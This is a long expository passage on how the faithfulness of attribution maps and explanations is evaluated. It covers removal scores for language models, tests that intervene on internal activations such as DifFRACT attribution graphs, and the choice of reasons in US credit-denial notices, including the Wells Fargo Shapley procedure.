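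Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the language model can do well without using the explanations. They balanced the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. Yet language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given a description of the task and the class names but no examples or explanations.

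To score 0.7, a language model must match at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier got half of the texts wrong, so matching all its correct answers would give a score of only 0.5, and the other 0.2 would have to come from matching its mistakes. Some of the same texts presumably mislead both models, so the language model could match some of those mistakes without the explanations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the language model learned anything from the explanations, and the relevant figure is the improvement over the same prompt without them.

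That improvement was small for word attributions, written justifications and concepts. Three of the four language models showed similar small gains, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder.

Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", is meant to make the language model learn from the examples and explanations, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that gave only the class the classifier had predicted, with no information about how the classifier reached its answer, and it beat every real concept-based method.

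They recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes, choosing tasks that the language model cannot already solve, and including the class-naming explanation as a control. They tested language models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use explanations better, but they would probably also be better at solving the task directly, which causes the problem.

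Poché and colleagues did not run a new comparison with people, so it remains unclear whether language models would rank attribution methods as human participants do. Colin and colleagues released the data from their experiment, so researchers could check by giving the same images and maps to language models that accept images and seeing whether Grad-CAM again helps with huskies but not with foxes.

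## Word-level maps in language models and tests on internal activations

Suppose a language model continues the text "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cal. The oldest is" with "Ann". A word-level map that marks "Ann" will probably get a high removal score, because the model is much less likely to answer "Ann" if the name is missing from the prompt. But the score would probably be high whether the model compared the ages or just repeated the first name in the prompt. The score supports the claim that the answer depends on the word, but it doesn't show how the model used it.

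Reordering the clauses would help here, since a model that repeats the first name would answer "Ben" to "Ben is older than Cal, and Ann is older than Ben". To find out whether the model ranks the three people by age before it answers, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

### Removing words from a prompt

Deleting a word moves every later word one place forward and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many programs therefore replace the word to keep the length the same. The attribution method ReAGent substitutes plausible alternatives, which keeps the text natural, but replacing "older" with "younger" reverses the information instead of removing it.

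*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes two further problems with perturbation tests on large language models. A model may have learned the answer in training, in which case removing the passage that states it changes nothing. As with the OR function, a map that marked the passage would then score poorly even if the model had relied on the passage when it was present. Removing words can also make the prompt so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, which lowers the probability of the original answer regardless of what the removed words meant.

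A classifier has one probability to watch, but a generated answer has many words. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) combines them into a single number:

f = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pₜ is the probability of word t in the original answer, given the altered prompt and the answer's earlier words. If the three words of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, then f is the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6. The experimenter can then plot deletion and insertion curves as usual.

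The model still sees the earlier words of the original answer, which can make up for what is missing from the prompt. If a long answer names Ann in its first sentence, the model can copy her name from there, and the probability of later mentions may hardly fall. *Tracing the Evidence* also prevents its deletion curves from rising, so they cannot show that removing a word made the answer more likely.

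Other tests remove whole sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces them with the symbol that normally marks the end of a text, but a prompt full of these symbols is unlike ordinary text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which needs no probabilities, has the model write new text with only the selected sentences, or without them, and compares the result with the original. Methods that match words did better under one of its similarity measures because the texts shared vocabulary. The score therefore also depends on the choice of similarity measure.

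### Scores that reward keeping more words

Soft removal is meant to be gentler than cutting words outright. In the version that Zhao and Shan designed for text generators, each word's attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is its chance of staying in the prompt. The experimenter sets the internal vectors of the other words to zero and measures how far the probabilities for the next word move. If D₀ is this distance when every vector is zero, then

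soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D when high-scoring words tend to stay) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = (D when high-scoring words tend to go) / D₀

Higher values are better for both scores, unlike the ordinary sufficiency score, for which lower is better. For longer answers, the experimenter repeats the measurement at every fifth generated word and averages the results.

Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this treats attribution methods unequally. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the attributions, so a method that gives higher numbers overall keeps more of the prompt. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so a random map keeps about half the text. The table shows the effect on soft sufficiency for film reviews classified by Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method,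 combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one word's representation at a time.

| Map | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times Input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

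Random maps came second. The evidence is less clear for soft comprehensiveness, where random maps removed the most words but scored 0.005, compared with 0.006 for DeepLIFT.

The correction raises every attribution in a map to the same power α, chosen so that the map's average equals a target π. Suppose one method gives a four-word text the map (0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01) and another gives it (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The maps rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.16 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. If π is 0.45, α is 0.5 for the first map and 1 for the second, so both become (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

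On the film reviews, attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places on soft sufficiency to the top two on this test, and random maps fell to last. Both methods also led on a second model, Mistral-7B. Value Zeroing's rise should be treated with some caution, because the method and the test both zero word representations.

Over all five datasets, random maps came last on corrected sufficiency for both models, but on corrected comprehensiveness they beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model. On one model, it would also have come fourth without a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores ran from about 1.6 to 2.4. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed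 the output more than zeroing the whole prompt did, which suggests that the partly zeroed prompts were themselves disruptive.

Most methods beat random maps only when more than half the words stayed in the prompt. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need a lot of context or the maps put the top words in the wrong order.

They also ran the test with the attention weights fixed at their values for the intact prompt, so removing a word could not change them. Grad-ELLM then dropped to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness for one model. A word can affect the output through its content or by changing where the model attends, and the ordinary test measures both effects together.

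The uncorrected scores remain in use. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), from April, ranks methods by them, along with several other removal scores.

### How often a score prefers a real map to a random one

Huang and Chan's random maps exposed a faulty score. Comparisons with random maps can also grade scores systematically, as Zhao and Aletras did with their soft scores. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two maps:

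diagnosticity = P(the score prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Since nobody knows which of two real maps is more faithful, they took u from an attribution method and v from a random number generator. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network. The table gives the averages over the datasets.

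| Score | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation with the output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation with the output as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

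The last score is very poor mostly because of ties. Removing one word seldom changes the class, so both maps usually get a 0, and ties count as failures here too. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need at most five runs of the model per map, whereas the two correlations need one run per word, or 193 for an average film review.

Even on comprehensiveness, the random map scored at least as well as the other map in about a quarter of the pairs. The scores can also give conflicting rankings for the same sentence. For "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's map ranked last of four by sufficiency but first by the share of words removed before the class changed.

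These percentages depend on the assumption that a method's map is nearly always more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is false for a fraction ε of the pairs, the estimated diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They argue that ε is small because the methods, unlike random maps, use the model, but they don't measure it. If ε were 0.1, the possible error would be as large as the gap between comprehensiveness and the weaker correlation score for BERT. An ε that large is plausible because several popular methods did no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

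Some of the maps, including LIME's, are also made by removing words, so a score based on removing words has a built-in bias toward them. People choosing a method need to distinguish good maps from mediocre ones, and a score that can distinguish a real map from noise may still be unable to do that.

### Models edited to have a known reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit a model so that the reason for its answer is known, instead of relying on the assumption. Their experiments evaluate scores for written explanations, in which a model gives its reasons in sentences, but not scores for attribution maps.

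In one task, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. One edited copy of the model has the information that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first copy but not for the second. For the first copy, a good score should be higher for this explanation than for "Rihanna is a lawyer".

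Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the scores alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. No score reliably rated the faithful explanation higher in more than 50 percent of cases. For example, the score that replaces the reasoning with dots rated it higher in 82 percent of fact-checking cases for Qwen but 28 percent for Gemma. The most consistent score, which paraphrases the reasoning, was significantly above 50 percent in five of eight measurements.

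One of the seven, CC-SHAP, does use word attributions. It checks whether the words that contributed to the answer also contributed to the explanation. But it uses those attributions to grade the explanation, so its results don't show whether the attributions are right.

Ties also affect these results. Two scores with only a few possible values came out between 0 and 8 percent, but this doesn't mean they were higher for the wrong explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava converted the dots score to a yes-or-no version, its result fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent.

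The known reason is also less certain than it seems, because the edit in the main experiments is a statement in the prompt, which the model may ignore. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but in fewer than half the cases in a task about capital cities. A score of 94 percent for CC-SHAP with Gemma on that task is therefore hard to interpret.

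### Changing activations inside the model

Editing a model's knowledge still doesn't show the steps between question and answer. Researchers can test a claim about those steps by changing an activation and checking whether later activations, or the output, change as they would if the claim were true. This can distinguish models that would have the same score on any removal test, as zeroing the hidden units did for two of the OR networks.

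*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one such test, the interchange intervention, which copies activations from one input to another. Suppose researchers hypothesize that some activation in the age example stores the oldest person. They could copy that activation from a prompt in which Dan is the oldest and see whether the model now answers "Dan". If it does, the activation controls the answer, but it might store only the next word to write and not the result of a comparison.

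In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested many predictions of this kind at once in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a text prompt into an image in four steps, starting from noise. They trained small networks to imitate some of the model's layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "red" or "cat". Mazur and colleagues then calculated an attribution graph, in which each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to a later one.

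They derived the graph from a simplified copy of the generator, so they checked it against the original:

1. They took the 30 features with the most influence in a graph.
2. For each ordered pair of these features, 870 in all, they calculated the predicted influence by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along each path and adding up the paths.
3. They ran the original generator with one feature's contribution subtracted from its layer's output at one position.
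4. They measured how much the signal driving each of the other 29 features changed.
5. They correlated the predicted influences with the measured changes.

If feature A has an arrow of weight 0.1 to feature B and an arrow of weight 0.5 to feature C, and C has an arrow of weight 0.4 to B, the predicted influence of A on B is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Over 86 graphs, the average rank correlation was 0.68 when the graph explained an image feature and 0.55 when it explained a text feature. Correlations for single graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the graphs capture something about the original generator's internal steps, because the test intervened on those steps and measured the consequences. But features with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect. The test also ignores signs, so a graph with every reinforcing arrow wrongly labeled as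 suppressing would get the same correlation.

Other experiments tested predictions about the finished image. In the graphs, about 90 percent of the influence on image features came from the text side of the network at the first of four steps, and only 5 percent at the last. Suppressing the text-side cat features should therefore remove the cat if done early but not if done late. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of 36 images, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none. The people who labelled the images did not know which version they were seeing. A removal score for the word "cat" would not show this timing, because the word would be missing from all four steps.

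### What internal interventions leave open

The result of an intervention depends on its strength. Mazur and colleagues found text features for "left" and "right" and pushed them in opposite directions to move a red object to the right of the picture. Multiplying the activations by 3 and −3 left 99 percent of the images unchanged. Multiplying by 10 and −10 moved the object in 85 percent, while 30 and −30 damaged most images beyond recognition. These features are never negative normally, so strong interventions like these create unfamiliar activations, much as black patches create unfamiliar photographs.

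A successful intervention doesn't prove that the graph is the only good description. The generator tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. Across eight prompts of this kind, suppressing the "red" feature and three others chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82 percent of images. Suppressing "red" and three features chosen because they tend to be active at the same time produced it in 77 percent. That difference is not significant, but the second method destroyed the object more often (22 percent against 14).

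The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, the features in the final graph account for only 46 percent of the quantity the graph is meant to explain, and 30 percent is error. Mazur and colleagues fix the attention weights when they build a graph, so it shows where information flows but not why the generator attends there. The 86 graphs came from their own case studies, not from a random sample.

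The choice of replacement value also affects tests on a model's internal activations. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads act as backups that take over when others fail, so removing a backup alone may have little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well rankings of heads identify these backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60 when the removed activations were replaced with zero and 0.75 when they were replaced with an average. A ranking that accounts for several heads failing together scored at least 0.94 under all four replacement rules tested.

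Removing a component can also show that a model depends on it without showing what it is for. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits in five language models. A circuit is a small set of components that seems to be responsible for a task. Removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing random components. But with one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The two methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 23 percent. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

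Copying activations can also miss a component that the task depends on. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that if a component has the same value in both prompts of a pair, copying it from one to the other changes nothing. The circuits in that study also fall short of the stricter test of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from any input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

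*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with this dependence by defining faithfulness only relative to a stated set of interventions and margin of error. It also requires that the model's training covered the altered states. The intervention in the DifFRACT test is clearly stated, removing one feature at one position. But the test predicts only the relative sizes of the effects, and the generator's training did not include runs with features removed.

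## Reasons for a credit denial: matching the score to the claim

US consumer lending law partly determines what an explanation must claim. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (U.S. Code, 2020), a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or disclose the right to request them, and any statement of reasons must contain the specific reasons for the refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the act's main regulation, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons, which must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

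The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough. But it must not leave out a principal reason, even one that makes little sense to the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason, the notice must name it.

Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to ask how to choose between removal scores that disagree. A notice is a short list of factors, much like the top-ranked features in an attribution map. It is meant to discourage discrimination, show applicants where they fell short and let them correct errors in their records. The duty to send notices remains, although in April 2026 the bureau finalized a rule that ends its use of statistical evidence of unintended bias under the act, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

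### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, assume a model that estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and a lender that declines anyone above a threshold. They pick an approved reference applicant, real or constructed, and divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The score f is the log odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)). With two factors, the first one's contribution is

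½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

where D marks the declined applicant's values and A the approved reference's. This averages the effect of switching factor 1 over the two possible settings of factor 2. With any number of factors, the contributions are Shapley values with the reference as the replacement value. They add up to the whole difference, and the factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons.

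Nair and colleagues' example uses simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers and a risk threshold of 25 percent. One declined applicant had an estimated risk of 29.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the reference, which was set at the 75th percentile of each variable. The age of the applicant's oldest credit product accounted for 59.5 percent of the difference in log odds, and the number of recent credit inquiries for 31.2 percent, so a denial notice would name these two factors.

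However, the reference is far from the threshold. In log odds, the applicant is at −0.88, the threshold at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. Only 0.22 of the 3.24 being explained lies between the applicant and approval. The other 93 percent separates an applicant who barely qualifies from an excellent one.

### An applicant with three adverse factors

The factor with the largest contribution is also not necessarily the one whose change would reverse the decision. Suppose a lender's model adds 30 risk points for late payments and 40 for having both a short credit history and high card balances, but none for having only one of those two. The lender declines anyone with more than 35 points. An applicant with all three problems has 70 points, and the reference applicant, who has none of them, has 0.

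| Factor | Contribution | Points if only this factor changes | Decision after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 40 | Declined |
| Short credit history | 20 | 30 | Approved |
| High card balances | 20 | 30 | Approved |

A notice with one reason would name late payments, even though changing any other factor alone would get the applicant approved and changing late payments alone would not. If the card balances on record were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them. The contributions are still correct, since late payments do account for the largest share of the 70 points, but an applicant may want to know which change would lead to approval.

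A different reference changes the contributions. Someone with late payments, a long history and low balances has 30 points and gets approved. The declined applicant has 40 more points than that person, with 20 from history, 20 from balances and none from late payments.

### Comparisons, judgements and how to combine them

Shanklin and colleagues describe a removal score as a set of comparisons between the original input and altered ones, a rule for judging the model's response in each comparison, and a way of combining the judgements. They rewrite eight existing scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The framework assumes a fixed model, so it does not cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR. The table shows three of the eight scores and the Wells Fargo procedure.

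| Score | Altered inputs | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changed by amounts drawn from a chosen distribution | The map predicts the change in output | Average squared error |
| Comprehensiveness | The top-ranked parts are missing | The output falls a lot | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the top-ranked parts remain | The output falls little | Only one comparison |
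| Wells Fargo ranking | Groups of factors switched to the reference's values | Larger falls go with switching more of the named reasons | Correlation |

Infidelity measures how well the map predicts changes in the model's output on altered inputs that the experimenter chooses. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the map determines which altered inputs the model is tested on.

Two maps for the applicant with 70 points show how much these choices matter. Both list the factors in the order of the table above. The shares map, (30, 20, 20), gives each factor's Shapley contribution. The single-change map, (30, 40, 40), gives the number of points the applicant would lose if that factor alone changed. For infidelity, one factor changes at a time. The other two scores use only the top factor, and the two factors tied for the top in the single-change map give the same result.

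| Score, in points | Good value | Shares map | Single-change map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | low | 267 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 30 | 40 |
| Sufficiency | low | 40 | 70 |

The single-change map scores better on infidelity and comprehensiveness. The shares map scores better on sufficiency because late payments are the only factor that adds points by itself. If all three factors change at once, the shares map also scores better on infidelity. It correctly predicts a fall of 70 points, which gives an infidelity of 0, while the single-change map predicts a fall of 110, which gives 1,600.

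Infidelity and comprehensiveness can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs and an output of 20, in which removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with these values has an infidelity of 0. But removing its two top-ranked inputs lowers the output by 14, while removing the other two lowers it by 19, so a map that ranks those two first scores higher on comprehensiveness.

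Nair and colleagues present the Wells Fargo ranking as a way to produce explanations, not to grade them, so it fits the framework less obviously. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, choosing the largest contributions is the same as maximizing a particular correlation. With three factors, the correlation is calculated across the six groups of one or two factors, all weighted equally. It is the correlation between the fall in points when a group changes and the share of the notice's reasons in that group. For the applicant above, it is 0.53 for a notice naming late payments and 0.11 for a notice naming either of the other factors.

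### Different claims or bad measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be read as making different claims. A notice that names late payments could mean that the risk would be lower without them, or that they would be enough on their own to make the risk high. The numbers in a map could be predictions, shares of a total or only a ranking. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but doesn't specify what the claim is, which alternatives it covers or how strictly it has to hold. They therefore call faithfulness incompletely specified, and conclude that scores often disagree because they test different claims.

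They also argue that the scores differ in the quantity they define, not in how precisely they calculate it, because each of the eight reconstructions reproduces the original score's rankings exactly. This is weaker support than it may seem, since the readings of two badly designed thermometers could also be defined exactly, and both might still be attempts to measure temperature. The framework also admits only scores based on the model's outputs, so unsurprisingly the eight share an output-based standard of accuracy. The argument from ambiguous explanations is stronger because it doesn't depend on which scores they selected.

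On the rival view, the scores are all meant to measure one thing, and some measure it badly. There is plenty of evidence that some do. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores ranked methods inconsistently from image to image. Black patches also lowered the breast MRI classifier's confidence almost wherever they were placed.

If measurement error is the main cause, the scores should agree more closely as the error shrinks. Researchers could test this by using models that handle altered inputs normally, calculating exactly, and averaging over many inputs. For the four-input model, every altered input is an ordinary input and everything can be calculated exactly, yet the scores still disagree. So the scores can disagree without measurement error, but one constructed model cannot show how much of the disagreement on real photographs comes from that error.

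A more informative experiment would run the model to test several claims stated beforehand. One claim might be that changing a particular factor lowers the output more than changing any other factor, and another that a particular factor is enough to keep the output high. If comprehensiveness were better at identifying true claims of the first kind and sufficiency at identifying true claims of the second, the two scores would be measuring different things. If one score did best on every claim, the others would be worse measures. The tests would have to use altered inputs that the scores had not used, since otherwise each score would by definition do best on the claim it corresponds to.

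Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement value is part of the claim or part of the measurement. It seems to depend on the case. In lending, the reference is part of the claim, because it makes sense to ask whom an applicant is risky compared with. In a breast scan, black patches only stand in for missing tissue, and the comparison with a patched scan is of no interest in itself. Disagreement between black patches and attention masking therefore looks more like measurement error.

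### What the credit setting settles

For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues see good reason to choose a reference tied to the approval standard, preferably one close to the threshold. The lender has to explain why it declined the application instead of approving it, and applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference and discuss using the nearest point on the threshold, although their worked example does not use it.

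The law does not require this choice. The other example method compares the applicant with all applicants, and lenders may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example.

Even when all the references are near the threshold, the choice among them can change the leading reason for a denial. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared 400 declined applicants in each of five runs with people who had only just passed. (Sudjianto is also an author of the Wells Fargo paper.) They chose 50 references for each applicant from this group, either at random or by how similarly the model's decision trees sorted them and the applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the declined applicants. Removing the model's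 errors, by replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula and keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7 percent.

One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with random references, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the difference in log odds and revolving credit contributed −0.07. Compared with similar references, delinquency contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14. All the similar references had also been late with payments, but on average they used only 27 percent of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. They treat the choice between the two groups as a policy decision that cannot be settled by calculation.

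Sudjianto and Burakov also measure how much information about default a characteristic adds to the rest of the record. Suppose 10 percent of applicants with the same other characteristics default, and knowing someone's use of revolving credit raises that person's estimated risk to 20 percent. The odds of default then rise by a factor of 2.25. This measure describes borrowers, not the lender's model, which might barely use the characteristic. They say explicitly that it does not count as a reason for a denial notice.

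There is no settled way to treat factors that act together. The CFPB's example methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard that adds up points. In a model with interactions, someone has to decide how to divide a joint effect among the factors. Shapley contributions avoid counting the full joint effect for several factors. That is a reasonable argument for using them if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the difference, but Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that requires this reading.

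The purposes of the notice give some support to another reading, in which the principal reasons are the factors whose correction would help most. For the applicant with 70 points, that would favor naming the short history or the high balances. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the same problem as removal tests on the OR function. If either of two adverse factors is enough for a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is counted as contributing to it.

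Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule to replace the Shapley ranking, but they ask lenders who use it to explain why shares of the difference should determine which reasons an applicant is told. They leave the rule for judging responses and the way of combining them to future work, so the credit setting determines only part of one of the three components.

### A checklist for reporting the choices

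In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a proposed checklist for authors and reviewers that would make many of these choices visible. It is not an agreed standard. The table lists its ten items alongside the paper's example, a decision-tree model of credit risk explained with SHAP.

| | What authors should state | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output to explain | Boosted decision trees; probability of default |
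| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the map | 14 columns of data |
| 3 | The reference | 1,000 training records |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Its value comes from a reference record, whatever the other features are |
| 5 | The path or sampling method | Exact calculation for trees |
| 6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold | Among others, contributions add up to the difference from the reference |
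| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
| 8 | Results of a randomization test | Similarity below 0.1 after randomizing the weights |
| 9 | At least one faithfulness score and one stability score | Infidelity of 0.012 under slight random noise |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Using the checklist would have revealed the distant reference in the Wells Fargo example. The checklist also helps when two methods produce different maps. Before reporting a disagreement, authors should check that both methods explain the same output using the same features, reference and meaning of absence, and that neither result is a poor approximation.

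But authors can complete every item without showing that their choices suit the purpose. The credit example compares an applicant with the training data, which may be a fair way to study the model, but not with people who only just passed. Its infidelity score tests predictions about the effect of slight random noise, whereas a denial notice concerns much larger differences, such as three late accounts instead of none. The example also omits the stability score that item 9 asks for. A lender using such a report to defend its notices would still have to explain why the training data and the infidelity score fit the reasons it gave.
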